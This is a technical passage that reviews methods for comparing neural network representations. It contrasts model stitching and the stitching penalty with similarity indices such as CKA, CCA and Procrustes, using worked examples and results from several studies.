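Similarity indices displaced stitching partly because they were easier to compute. Raghu and colleagues point out that SVCCA takes much less computation than methods that train an extra network for each comparison, and they cite the 2015 stitching paper as an example of such methods. This let them compare every layer at many points during training with every layer of the finished network, and they found that layers near the input settle first.

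Training the stitching layers for the all-pairs test on CNET took about 270 million image presentations in total, more than twice what Yosinski and colleagues used to train an entire network. CKA only requires running a few thousand images through each network once and then multiplying matrices.

A similarity index needs no labels, so it can be applied to networks trained on different tasks and to untrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with others trained on CIFAR-100. The early layers were similar and the late ones less so, which agrees with the stitching results for the Places network, which fitted AlexNet well at C1 and badly at C5. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower.

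CCA and CKA are also symmetric, which makes it easy to sort many networks into groups. But a symmetric index gives the same value in both directions, so it cannot show the asymmetry seen in stitching within CNET, where deep layers replaced early ones far better than early layers replaced deep ones.

### Checking the indices against behaviour

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) separate representational measures, which compare activations, from functional measures, which compare outputs on a task. Unit matching, CCA and CKA are representational. Such measures must specify which differences to ignore, because unit 10 in one network does not correspond to unit 10 in another. Functional measures mostly avoid this problem, since output 10 stands for the same class in both networks.

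According to the survey, two networks with different outputs must have different representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference. But networks can reach the same outputs through quite different representations. Almudévar and Ortega count stitching as a functional method, on the grounds that a good result implies comparable information for the task. It is unusual among functional methods because it does not compare the two networks' own outputs and still requires a choice of permitted maps.

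A similarity index is of limited use if its value is unrelated to how networks behave. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested this connection directly in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They wanted an index to respond to changes that affect behaviour (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity).

To test specificity, they compared pairs of 12-layer BERT networks, which are transformers that process text, with different random initialisations. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network, so initialisation affected the measure more than even large differences in depth. CKA did better, and could distinguish layer 7 of the other network from layers 4 and 10 of the same one. This is consistent with the transformer result of Kornblith and colleagues, who only ranked the second network's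 layers against one another.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components, the directions of variation, from BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance. At each step they trained a linear classifier on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy was 80% with all components, and chance was 50%. They counted a change as detectable once an index gave a greater distance between the damaged and original layers than between two networks with different random starts.

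| Index | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the damage until the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. This is unsurprising because, in CKA's formula, directions with little variance contribute almost nothing to the score, even when a classifier relies on them.

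The Procrustes distance in the table, an older measure, rotates one layer to lie as close as possible to the other and reports the remaining distance. Like CKA, it ignores rotations, but it sums the singular values of YᵀX (the strengths of the links between the layers along separate directions), while CKA sums their squares. A link ten times stronger than another therefore counts ten times as much in Procrustes and a hundred times as much in CKA.

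Ding and colleagues then turned these tests into benchmarks with 30,480 examples in all. In each set of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference and tested whether a greater distance from it on an index went with a greater difference in accuracy. Procrustes did consistently well, while CCA and CKA each did poorly on the kind of test it had failed before. The indices could sometimes predict accuracy on data unlike the training data, but on one set of networks none did better than chance.

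These benchmarks covered only five indices. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) note that earlier comparisons, including one by Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), were limited to the few most popular measures. Their benchmark covers 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether networks that are further apart according to an index also differ more in their predictions. One test compares accuracy, and the other compares answers to individual inputs, which is stricter because two networks can have equal accuracy and make different mistakes.

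Three of the other four tests use networks trained to differ in a known way. One compares networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or fully random labels. Another adds artificial clues to the training data that reveal the right answer with varying reliability, and tests whether an index can separate networks by how reliable their clues were. A third varies how much the training images or texts were altered. The remaining test checks whether the layers of a single network become less similar as the distance between them grows, so it needs no specially trained networks.

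The benchmark's creators acknowledge that both approaches have weaknesses. If two networks give different answers, the cause may lie in the final classifier rather than the representations. A test with constructed groups is only as reliable as the assumption that networks within a group are more alike internally. No general ground truth can settle the matter, because networks can resemble each other in accuracy, in robustness or in the features they use, and similarity in one respect does not guarantee similarity in another.

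Newer work still uses ReSi to test its proposals. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) proposes a method that compares whole networks over several layers at once. It tests this method against the 24 existing indices and describes the performance of such measures as "very task-dependent".

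## The 2021 revival by Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak

By 2021 most comparisons of networks relied on similarity indices, especially CKA. Bansal and colleagues, then at Harvard, argued that stitching was the better tool. They used it to study whether all good networks learn much the same representations, a broader question than whether two particular networks match.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak describe two extreme scenarios for how the internal features of trained networks compare. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces its own features, incompatible with those from other runs. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, successful networks learn roughly the same features, and better networks learn better versions of them. Stitching can test two predictions of the Anna Karenina scenario. The early layers of one good network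 should work in another, however each was trained, and the early layers of a strong network should improve a weak one.

### The stitching penalty

Lenc and Vedaldi had reported the error of each stitched network and left readers to compare it with the receiver's. Bansal and colleagues turned this comparison into a definition. For a sender representation φ, a receiver that computes ψ′(φ′(x)), and a family 𝒮 of permitted stitching layers,

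$$\text{stitching penalty} = \min_{E \in \mathcal{S}} L\big(\psi'(E\,\phi)\big) - L\big(\psi'(\phi')\big)$$

where L is the loss or the error rate on the task. If the receiver is wrong on 5% of the test images and the best stitched network on 7%, the penalty is 2 points. If the best stitched network is wrong on only 4%, the penalty is −1.

When the penalty is zero or negative, φ is at least as good as the receiver's own early layers for this receiver and this task. (Both the preprint and the published version have "non-negative" at this point, apparently a slip, since a positive penalty means that the stitched network does worse.)

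A network stitched to itself has a penalty of at most zero, because the formula takes the minimum over all permitted maps and the identity is one of them. The penalty is below zero if some other map works better. Nobody can compute the minimum exactly, so Bansal and colleagues approximate it by gradient descent on the training images and then measure the error on test images. If the training doesn't reach the minimum, the measured penalty is too high.

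Most of their experiments use ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They cut the networks between residual blocks, always at the same position in sender and receiver. The stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution with batch normalisation before and after it. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel to a standard average and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. After training, it is a fixed affine step for each channel, so it makes the map easier to train without making it more powerful. At the widest layers of ResNet-18, which have 512 channels, the convolution has 262,144 weights, a little over 2% of the network's total.

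Bansal and colleagues chose this family partly so that the stitched network would have the same architecture as its parents, with E merged into a neighbouring layer. This works in a plain chain of layers, but only at some cuts in a residual network, because a shortcut that copies its input has no weights for E to merge into. Networks stitched at the other cuts have one extra linear step, which probably makes little difference.

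### Between plugging in and retraining

Training only a small layer avoids the problems of training nothing and of training everything above the cut. Plugging φ directly into ψ′ fails even for networks that differ only in the order of their channels. Retraining all the late layers, which Bansal and colleagues call full fine-tuning, is too lenient a test, because those layers have enough weights to perform well on almost any input. In an appendix, the group froze the early layers of an untrained 164-layer ResNet and trained everything above them. By this test, the random layers looked much more like trained ones than they did under stitching.

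A third option is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on φ. Probes suit late layers, where the classes are already nearly separable. Even a good early layer does badly on a probe because later layers do most of the recognition, so the early layers of an excellent network would score below the late layers of a poor one. A probe also can't show whether one network could use another's features. Stitching instead passes the early features to the receiver's remaining layers, which already form a powerful nonlinear classifier.

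At the last cut, though, stitching becomes a linear probe. As with ResNet-50 in the 2018 study, only an average over the grid and one linear layer remain after the cut. A low penalty there therefore shows that the sender's features separate the classes, but it depends very little on the receiver.

### The untrained sender

A stitching layer trained on labels might learn the task by itself, and a low penalty would then not be evidence about the sender. Bansal and colleagues checked this by using an untrained network with random weights as the sender, the control that was missing in 2015. They report in the main text that the penalty was high, especially at late layers, and conclude that the stitching layer does not learn the task by itself.

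In the appendix, Bansal and colleagues also report that the penalty was low at the early layers. CKA followed the same pattern, and they conclude that the early layers of a trained network behave much like random ones. Hernandez and colleagues saw the same thing in their own controls, but suggest instead that a map can easily undo the first few random layers and give the receiver usable input. Under either explanation, a low penalty near the input is poor evidence that two networks have *learned* the same features. The zeros at C1 in the 2015 table therefore seem to be weaker evidence too, although AlexNet is a different network and nobody ran this control on it.

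It would make sense to report the untrained sender's penalty next to every other penalty and to interpret only the gap between them. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes using stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure unwanted learning.

The group also tried five filter widths in the stitching layer, from 1×1 to 9×9, and found minimal effect on the test error. This makes it less worrying that the 2015 paper did not specify its filter width. But the test used two trained ResNet-18s, which already stitch almost perfectly with 1×1 filters, so even a 9×9 layer, with 81 times as many weights, could hardly lower the error. An untrained sender would have been a harder test, because its penalty would have fallen if the stitching layer were powerful enough to learn the task.

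### Irrelevant features

Bansal and colleagues give four reasons for preferring stitching to CKA. The one with the clearest mathematics is that CKA counts all features, including those the task does not need. In their example, adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, although nothing useful has changed.

Suppose φ has 100 uncorrelated features, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1, and φ′ consists of the same 100 features plus 1,000 independent noise coordinates, also with a variance of 1. The covariance matrix of φ is the 100×100 identity, whose Frobenius norm is √100. That of φ′ is the 1,100×1,100 identity, with a norm of √1100. The covariance between the two is the 100×100 identity next to a block of zeros, so its squared norm is 100. Putting these into the CKA formula gives

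$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{1100}} = \sqrt{\frac{100}{1100}} \approx 0.30$$

A linear stitching layer recovers φ exactly from φ′, with weights of 1 on the original features and 0 on the noise. The penalty for using φ′ in place of φ is therefore at most zero.

In practice, this matters more when the noise is stronger. If each noise coordinate has variance 0.1 instead of 1, √1100 becomes √110 and the CKA is 0.95. So CKA is badly misleading only if the irrelevant features vary about as much as the relevant ones or vastly outnumber them. Kornblith and colleagues would add that trained networks share the directions of greatest variance.

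A measure that isn't affected by information the task doesn't need also can't show which evidence a network relies on, if either kind is enough for the right answer. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with the same kind of stitching layer as Bansal and colleagues. They put coloured backgrounds behind the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. They trained one network to name the digit while the colour varied at random, and another to name the colour while the digit varied at random. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images in which each digit always had its own colour. At every cut, the stitched network was more accurate on these images than the digit network alone.

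To rule out the possibility that some information about shape might have passed through the colour network, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour with no digit, and trained and tested the stitching layer on the same kind of patches. The receiver was trained only on grey digits, which it classified with 99.0% accuracy. The stitched network reached 100% on the patches at every cut.

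Finally, Smith and colleagues used no sender at all. They drew one random vector for each class, added noise to make many examples of it, and passed these through a stitching layer into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two cuts, 96.6% at the third, and 100% from the fourth on, compared with 76.1% for the receiver on real photographs. They think the noise works because it is well clustered by class, and accuracy fell when they spread the clusters out.

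In fairness to Bansal and colleagues, the noise vectors contain everything the task requires, since each one identifies its class. These last tests also differ from the 2021 set-up, because the stitching layer trains on a different task from the receiver's. The colour and digit networks, however, do the same task on the same images, and the penalty there can be low even when the two networks have learned completely different rules. The untrained sender can't reveal this problem, because its features are not clustered by class.

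### Asymmetry, units and invariance

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is symmetric, so it can't show which of two representations is better. The stitching penalty can, because it depends on which network supplies the early layers. It is negative when the stitched network outperforms the original, as when VGG-16's features improved AlexNet.

Smith and colleagues found a problem with reading a negative penalty as "better" when they swapped their senders and receivers. The colour network's features improved the digit network, and at some layers the digit network's features also improved the colour network, which would make each better than the other. Even stitching the digit network to itself produced a gain. The definition allows this because E can compute something useful itself, such as a colour cue that the receiver did not use. The receiver stitched to itself is therefore a fairer baseline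 than the receiver alone.

Stitching also has the advantage of measuring similarity in accuracy points, which are easier to interpret than CKA scores. Nobody can say what the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and a CKA of 0.8 amounts to. A stitching penalty of 3 points on CIFAR-10 means that replacing the early layers lowers accuracy by at most 3 points, since a better map might exist. The same penalty is a larger relative increase in errors for a more accurate receiver. Three points means 60% more mistakes for a receiver that is wrong on 5% of images, and 12% more for one that is wrong on 25%.

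Bansal and colleagues also object that CKA has the wrong invariances. It ignores every rotation of the feature space, including a fixed shuffle of the grid positions. If a layer scrambled its 13×13 grid in the same way for every image, its CKA with the unscrambled version would be exactly 1, yet the next layer's filters couldn't detect edges or shapes in it. A 1×1 convolution can't move anything between positions, so it couldn't undo the shuffle, and the stitching penalty would be large.

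With stitching, the researcher chooses the invariance by choosing 𝒮. Bansal and colleagues describe the invariance of their 1×1 layer as much weaker than that of CKA. That is right about positions, but within a position the layer is more permissive than CKA, because it can rescale channels, mix them unevenly or drop them, none of which a rotation can do. How permissive the layer should be in each respect depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, scrambling the grid of positions loses no information, and it is a problem only for a receiver that relies on neighbouring positions belonging together.

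Bansal and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of stitching. The result depends on the task, so the same two layers can match for one set of labels and not for another, and each comparison requires training a layer. In the preprint, they nevertheless call stitching "a much better suited tool" for studying representations. In the published version, they claim only that it can be better suited in various scenarios.

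### Where the two measures part

The case for stitching rests mostly on experiments in which it disagrees with CKA:

| Networks compared | Linear CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | varies, can be near 0 | at most about 3 points of added error |
| SimCLR and supervised, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to 0.9 | at most 3 points of added error |
| 5,000 and 25,000 training images | can be near 0 | more images improve the receiver |
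| A quarter and twice the usual width | 0.7 to 0.9 | the wider sender improves the receiver |
| Half and full training time | similar | longer training improves the receiver |

To compare random initializations, Bansal and colleagues trained two networks of each of several designs, including ResNet-18 at half, normal and double width, ResNet-164, a plain five-layer network, and a vision transformer. The two networks in each pair could be stitched together at every cut with little added error. Pairs trained on separate sets of images gave similar results.

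Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak cite *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) for the low CKA values. Nguyen and colleagues compared small, wide and deep networks trained from different random starts. The small networks resembled one another layer by layer. The wide and deep networks had what they call a block structure, a long run of layers with very similar activations, and these layers were highly dissimilar from one network to the next.

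Networks can have a lot in common even when their CKA is near zero. Suppose two layers share 100 uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, and each also has one feature of its own with a variance of 100. The squared norm of the covariance between the layers is 100, and each layer's own covariance matrix has a norm of √10,100. The CKA is then 100/10,100, or about 0.01, though a stitching layer could recover all 100 shared features. This example doesn't show whether the blocks are like this. Nguyen and colleagues measured CKA on their own networks and Bansal and colleagues measured penalties on theirs, so the first row of the table may not describe the same networks in both columns.

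The SimCLR comparison is cleaner, since both measures were applied to the same pair of ResNet-18s. SimCLR trains a network without labels by making two altered copies of each photograph and adjusting the weights until the copies have similar representations and different photographs have dissimilar ones. A linear classifier, trained with labels, is then added on top. CKA similarity is lower between a SimCLR network and a supervised one than between two supervised networks from different random starts. The stitching penalty, however, is in the same range for both kinds of pair, and it stays low when SimCLR is the receiver. On ImageNet, ResNet-50s trained with SimCLR and two other self-supervised methods also worked as senders for a supervised receiver, adding at most 5 points of error.

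Bansal and colleagues conclude that the SimCLR features differ "only superficially", in directions that don't matter for classification. "Superficially" goes further than the evidence, because features that don't help sort small photographs into ten classes may be useful for something else. CKA may have detected a real difference that CIFAR-10 labels don't depend on. The low penalties at the middle cuts are the most informative. Near the input, even an untrained network does well, and at the last cut, stitching amounts to training a linear classifier on SimCLR's features, which is how the SimCLR network got its own classifier.

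This fits a more general result in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, which derives an upper bound on the stitching error from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. Good alignment therefore limits the stitching error, but stitching between poorly aligned layers need not fail.

The group also changed the labels. They trained one sender only to tell animals from objects, and others with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels replaced by random ones. When they stitched the first half of each sender's layers into a normal CIFAR-10 network, those layers worked as well as the receiver's own, except when the sender's labels were fully random. This suggests that ordinary training makes these layers interchangeable only if the labels have some relation to the images.

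### More data, more training, more width

The "more is better" experiments test whether a stronger sender improves a weaker receiver. The receiver in the data experiment had trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the senders on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000. At the first few layers, the choice of sender made little difference. In the middle of the network, performance fell quickly as the sender's training set got smaller, and the receiver performed better with features learned from 25,000 images than it did by itself.

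This was not guaranteed, because a network trained on more data could have learned different kinds of features that a network trained on less data could not use. Bansal and colleagues give the example of one network that has learned only simple features, such as the presence of sky, and another that has learned only complex ones, such as a blue eye.

The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because the paper does not say whether the stitching layer trains on the receiver's 10,000 images or on all 50,000 in the task's training set. If it trains on all 50,000, some of the improvement could come from labels that the receiver was not trained on. The comparison between senders is more reliable than the comparison with the receiver alone, because any improvement from the stitching layer itself is possible with all three senders.

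Since the early layers seemed to need little data, the group tried training them on fewer images. They froze about half of the layers from a network trained on 5,000 images and trained the rest on the full set. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2 points of the original's according to the main text, or about 3 according to the appendix. This practical success doesn't depend on any view about what similarity is.

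The pattern was the same for training time. Senders trained for 40, 80 and 160 passes through the data were stitched into a receiver trained for 80. Longer training improved their features, which stayed compatible with the receiver. The networks trained for 80 and 160 passes were also similar by CKA, so the two measures differ here only in that CKA can't show which network is better.

For width, Bansal and colleagues compared ResNet-18s with 0.25, 1 and 2 times the usual number of channels. Wider senders improved narrower receivers, but not the other way round. A wider sender also gives the stitching layer more input channels and more weights, which may account for part of the gain. In their summary, they classify the CKA for width as "far", although it is between 0.7 and 0.9. CKA has no agreed scale, so it is hard to see why 0.7 should count as far, and their own complaint about units applies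 here.

All the 2021 experiments used images. In *Understanding the Inner-Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown (2024) used stitching and found that more data and larger width also give language models features that improve weaker language models.

Based on their results with random starts, Bansal and colleagues conjecture that two networks of the same design, trained by stochastic gradient descent from different random starts and on separate samples of the same kind of data, will almost always stitch together at every layer with a low penalty. They call this stitching connectivity. They propose it for "natural" architectures and data, and their evidence comes from a handful of designs trained on CIFAR-10 and similar images.

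### Does the intuition support the measure?

Bansal and colleagues write that their results "are not surprising", because practitioners already believed that good networks learn similar things and that more resources lead to better features. They present the stitching results as quantitative evidence for these beliefs, and they also cite stitching's closer agreement with them as an advantage over CKA.

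The same experiments can't both validate stitching and show that good networks are alike. If we already know that good networks are alike, a measure that rates them as different has failed, and the low penalties support stitching. Otherwise, the low penalties are evidence of similarity only to the extent that we trust stitching for other reasons. Someone who believed that good networks differ internally could look at the same table and conclude that CKA was right and that stitching is too easy to satisfy.

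When Kornblith and colleagues recommended CKA, they had also relied on an expectation that a layer should be most similar to the layer at the same position in a retrained copy. But their test was harder to pass by accident, since the corresponding layer had to score highest out of nine. Bansal and colleagues stitched only corresponding layers, so a measure that rated nearly every pair of layers as similar would have produced the same low penalties. Hernandez and colleagues later found a triangle of high accuracy among the other pairs. They point out that this doesn't contradict the 2021 results. It does make the low penalties weaker evidence of a specific match than they appeared to be.

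Testing stitching on cases where the answer is known in advance avoids this circularity. Stitching gives the right answer for the noise coordinates, and for the untrained sender at late layers. It gives the wrong answer for the colour and digit networks if the aim is to find out whether two networks have learned the same thing. Smith and colleagues therefore call for controlled benchmarks in place of what is "intuitively expected", and the tests with constructed groups in the benchmark of Klabunde and colleagues follow the same principle. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) instead tries to repair the method. It attributes the failure to ordinary stitching not accounting for which changes to the input each network ignores. It proposes training the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's internal activations from the cut up to the second-to-last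 layer, rather than only its final output.

Two experiments support the claim about compatibility without any appeal to intuition, and either could have failed. A supervised network's late layers can classify photographs from SimCLR's early features after a linear map, and a network trained on 10,000 images improves when given features learned from 25,000. But inferring from this compatibility that the networks have "the same internal representations" assumes the conclusion.

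## The 2021 study by Csiszárik and colleagues of matching and similarity indices

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to ask whether good networks are alike. In the same year, Csiszárik and colleagues at the Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics in Budapest independently started from compatible pairs of layers and asked, "in what way are two representations similar, once we know that they are similar?" For this question the fitted stitching layer matters as much as the accuracy, because its matrix shows how the sender's channels combine to replace each of the receiver's. The group fitted the layer both with and without the task, and researchers later disagreed about which method to use.

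### Fitting the map with and without the task

Csiszárik and colleagues call the part of a network before the cut its representation map (φ in the earlier sections) and the part after the cut its task map (ψ). Direct matching uses only the two representation maps, while task-loss matching also uses the receiver's task map. They usually score both methods by relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy as a percentage of the receiver's.

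For direct matching, let A be a table of the sender's activations and B a table of the receiver's. Each row is one position in one image and each column is one channel. Multiplying A by a matrix M applies the same map at every position, just as a 1×1 convolution does. The best M makes AM as close as possible to B:

$$\min_M \|AM - B\|_F, \qquad M = A^{\dagger}B$$

A† is the pseudoinverse of A, which equals (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ when no column of A is a weighted sum of the others. An extra column of ones in A supplies the bias. The formula gives the answer in one step, without gradient descent, so training cannot get stuck.

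Suppose that each layer has two channels, and that the activations at three positions are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\3&0\\3&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Then

$$M=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&7\\6&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of M computes the receiver's first channel as three times the sender's second, which matches the true values exactly. The second column gives 3, 1 and 4 for the receiver's second channel, whose true values are 2, 0 and 5. The total squared error is 3, and no other matrix has a smaller one.

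Two variants restrict M. The first, the orthogonal Procrustes solution, allows only rotations and reflections. The best such map is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of AᵀB. This decomposition splits the matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch, and another rotation or reflection. In the example, the best map is almost a pure swap of the two channels. Its squared error is about 24.7 because it cannot multiply anything by three.

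Reduced-rank regression instead limits M to rank k, so what the sender passes on must fit into k numbers per position. It first computes the unrestricted M, then keeps only the k strongest directions of AM. With k = 1, the squared error in the example rises from 3 to about 9.5.

In task-loss matching, Csiszárik and colleagues trained M by gradient descent through the frozen receiver, using the receiver's own class probabilities as the target. These are called soft labels because they give every class a probability instead of naming a single correct one.

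In the example, suppose the receiver answers "yes" whenever its second channel is above 0.5. Its own answers are yes, no and yes, but with the least-squares map it answers yes all three times. Changing the 1 in M to 0 makes the predictions 3, 0 and 3. The squared error rises from 3 to 5, but all three answers are now right. Training on the task can find this better map, whereas least squares doesn't take the threshold into account. Lenc and Vedaldi had found the same conflict between reconstruction and classification in their flip tests.

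Csiszárik and colleagues combined the two methods by starting task-loss training from the least-squares solution. They compared stitching layers trained from 50 random starts with layers trained from 50 least-squares starts. Most runs reached similar accuracy, but some random starts ended in poor solutions, while the least-squares starts did consistently well. Li and colleagues had given up on deeper layers because they could not rule out bad training, and the least-squares start makes that much less of a concern.

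### Matching networks from different random starts

The main experiment used three network designs. Tiny-10 is a plain ten-layer network with an average accuracy of 86.55% on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-20 is a small residual network with an average of 91.95%. Inception V1, a larger network whose blocks run filters of several widths in parallel, was trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes each. The two networks in each pair had the same design but different initial weights and a different order of training images. Each result is an average over ten runs.

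Without a map, the stitched networks did worse than random guessing. Their cross-entropy, a loss that is higher when a network gives the right answer a lower probability, averaged 6.99 for Tiny-10 and 4.69 for ResNet-20. Giving all ten classes equal probability would score 2.3, so the unmapped networks must have been confident in wrong answers.

Task-loss matching gave nearly perfect relative accuracy at most layers of ResNet-20, and accuracy did not collapse at any layer of Tiny-10. The worst result was 80%, after ResNet-20's first convolution. This seems surprising, since stitching AlexNet at its first layer had caused no loss of accuracy in 2015. The number of filters may explain the difference. ResNet-20's first convolution has only 16 filters, and each covers a 3×3 patch in three colours, or 27 numbers. The filters can therefore preserve at most 16 of these 27 dimensions. Two networks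 may preserve different ones, and no linear map can recover a dimension that the first network has dropped.

Direct matching did well in the middle of ResNet-20 and at almost every layer of Tiny-10, but its accuracy collapsed at several other layers. Procrustes matching did as well as ordinary least squares on later layers, where a rotation or reflection seems to capture most of what a linear map can.

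For Inception V1, Csiszárik and colleagues also used a sender trained on ImageNet. The table shows relative accuracy at four of the nine cuts, from early to late:

| Cut after | CelebA sender, direct | CelebA sender, task loss | ImageNet sender, direct | ImageNet sender, task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3b | 98.73% | 99.86% | 95.90% | 99.62% |
| 4b | 99.21% | 99.84% | 96.74% | 99.22% |
| 4d | 98.80% | 99.91% | 93.45% | 98.42% |
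| 5b | 99.92% | 100.08% | 95.57% | 97.02% |

These figures overstate how much of the receiver's learning is kept, because most of the 40 attributes are either common or rare. Always giving the more frequent answer already reaches a relative accuracy of 87.63%, as Csiszárik and colleagues point out. Measured from that baseline, the ImageNet sender at 5b keeps about 76% of what the receiver had learned, not 97%. With direct matching at 4d, it keeps less than half. The CelebA sender keeps more than 98% with task-loss matching at every cut, so the result for different random starts still holds.

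Relative accuracy also rose with width when the group stitched pairs of ResNet-20s with one to four times the usual number of channels. But widening the networks also enlarges the stitching layer, which has 16 times as many weights at four times the width. Doubling the width gives the first layer 32 filters, each applied to a patch of 27 numbers. Together they can preserve the whole patch, so a linear map could build any other network's first-layer filters exactly, whatever the two networks had learned.

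The group also tried to improve direct matching on Tiny-10 by weighting some errors more heavily than others. Weighting them by the gradient of the receiver's output with respect to each activation brought no consistent gain, perhaps because a gradient describes only the effect of very small errors. Giving more weight to large activations improved accuracy significantly. This suggests that plain least squares does poorly partly because it puts too much weight on weak activations that the receiver hardly uses.

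### High accuracy with a lower CKA

Csiszárik and colleagues then used stitching to test similarity indices. They started from the least-squares map at the third layer of Tiny-10, trained it on the task, and tracked the CKA between the receiver's own activations and those the stitching layer produced. CKA fell as the stitched network improved. The share of variance the map explained also fell, but this was unavoidable because training had started from the map that explains the most.

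CCA could not detect the change, because it is invariant to every invertible linear map and the stitching layer is such a map. SVCCA scores jumped by large amounts, but on average they did not track performance.

In a second test, they stitched a ResNet-20 of triple width to itself. The stitching layer started as the identity, so the stitched network was at first identical to the original. They then trained the layer to lower the CKA while keeping the network's accuracy. After two passes through the data, CKA had fallen below 0.7 and accuracy had hardly changed. This CKA was lower than the average of 0.92, across all layers, for independently trained ResNets matched by stitching.

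Two layers can therefore have a CKA of 0.7 even though one can replace the other with no loss in performance. The training was designed to find such a case, so it does not show how often one arises naturally, though the first test suggests that ordinary task-loss training moves in the same direction. The reverse failure, a CKA of 1 between layers that cannot replace each other, is easier to produce, as in the earlier example of the scrambled grid. CKA is also useless as an objective for direct matching, because it ignores rotations and so gives the right map the same score as any rotated version of it.

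The CKA experiment can also be used to argue against stitching, because it tests how much freedom task-loss matching has. If a map can keep full accuracy while moving the activations well away from the receiver's own, full accuracy does not show that the map has reproduced the receiver's representation.

### What the fitted matrices look like

To find out how much information has to pass between the networks, the group limited the stitching layer for Tiny-10 to ranks of 4, 8 and 16. For task-loss matching, they wrote M as the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. At each rank, task-loss matching beat reduced-rank least squares. Least squares keeps the directions that explain the most variance, so these cannot be the directions that matter most for the task. This is a problem for SVCCA, which begins by discarding low-variance directions.

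Csiszárik and colleagues also penalised the absolute values of the weights, as Li and colleagues had done, and set the smallest ones to zero. When about 80% to 90% of the weights were zero, the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply, but task-loss matching still found useful maps. The maps can therefore be somewhat sparse, but the group concludes that the relationship between two layers is usually more than a pairing of individual channels.

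The fitted map is not unique. Another training run would give a different matrix, so no single matrix is the only translation between two networks. Csiszárik and colleagues took pairs of good maps, M₁ and M₂, trained from different random starts, and tested the blends λM₁ + (1 − λ)M₂ for values of λ between 0 and 1. On most layers the blends worked about as well as the two original maps, so the good maps belong to a connected region. On the first three layers of Tiny-10 the blends did worse, even though both original maps were accurate.

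### When another layer fits as well as the layer itself

The group mostly stitched corresponding layers. In one check they stitched layers at different depths, but where the grids differed in size they only stitched from an earlier layer to a later one, because they thought it questionable to enlarge a grid without additional information. They therefore largely avoided the late-to-early stitches that had worked so well in 2018.

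Balogh and Jelasity included them when they stitched each of their networks to itself. They used the task-loss settings of the Budapest study, but with the correct labels as targets in place of soft ones. The relative accuracies for three of the eight ResNet-18 blocks as senders were:

| Sender block | Into 1 | Into 2 | Into 3 | Into 4 | Into 5 | Into 6 | Into 7 | Into 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
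| 1 | 100% | 98% | 95% | 86% | 74% | 62% | 49% | 40% |
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 82% | 70% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last block can replace any of the others with no visible loss in performance. This is how a layer can score as more similar to another layer than to itself. In ResNet-18, the margins must often be tiny, since so many of the scores round to 100%. The layers are then nearly tied, which is less striking than a clear reversal, but the ranking is just as useless for finding the most similar layer.

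To test their suspicion that these scores depend on abnormal activations, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector network for each layer. Each detector first learned to classify the receiver's real activations. It then learned to give low scores, called energies, to activations from CIFAR-10-like images and high ones to activations from unrelated images. They used the AUROC to measure how well the detector distinguished stitched activations from real ones. The AUROC is the probability that a random stitched activation gets a higher energy than a random real one, so 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance and 1 means it separates the two perfectly.

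When they stitched the last block of ResNet-18 into the first, the relative accuracy was 100% and the AUROC was 1.00, so the receiver classified correctly from input that was always recognisable as foreign. When they stitched early blocks to themselves, the AUROC stayed between 0.52 and 0.65, but for block 6 it was 0.89, although the map had started as the identity.

For block 8 stitched into block 7 it was only 0.10, because the detector gave most of the stitched activations lower energies than the real ones. The detector could still separate the two groups, so the low score does not show that the stitched activations were normal. They may have been exaggeratedly typical of their class, which would fit the suggestion by Hernandez and colleagues that a map can produce a generic example for the receiver.

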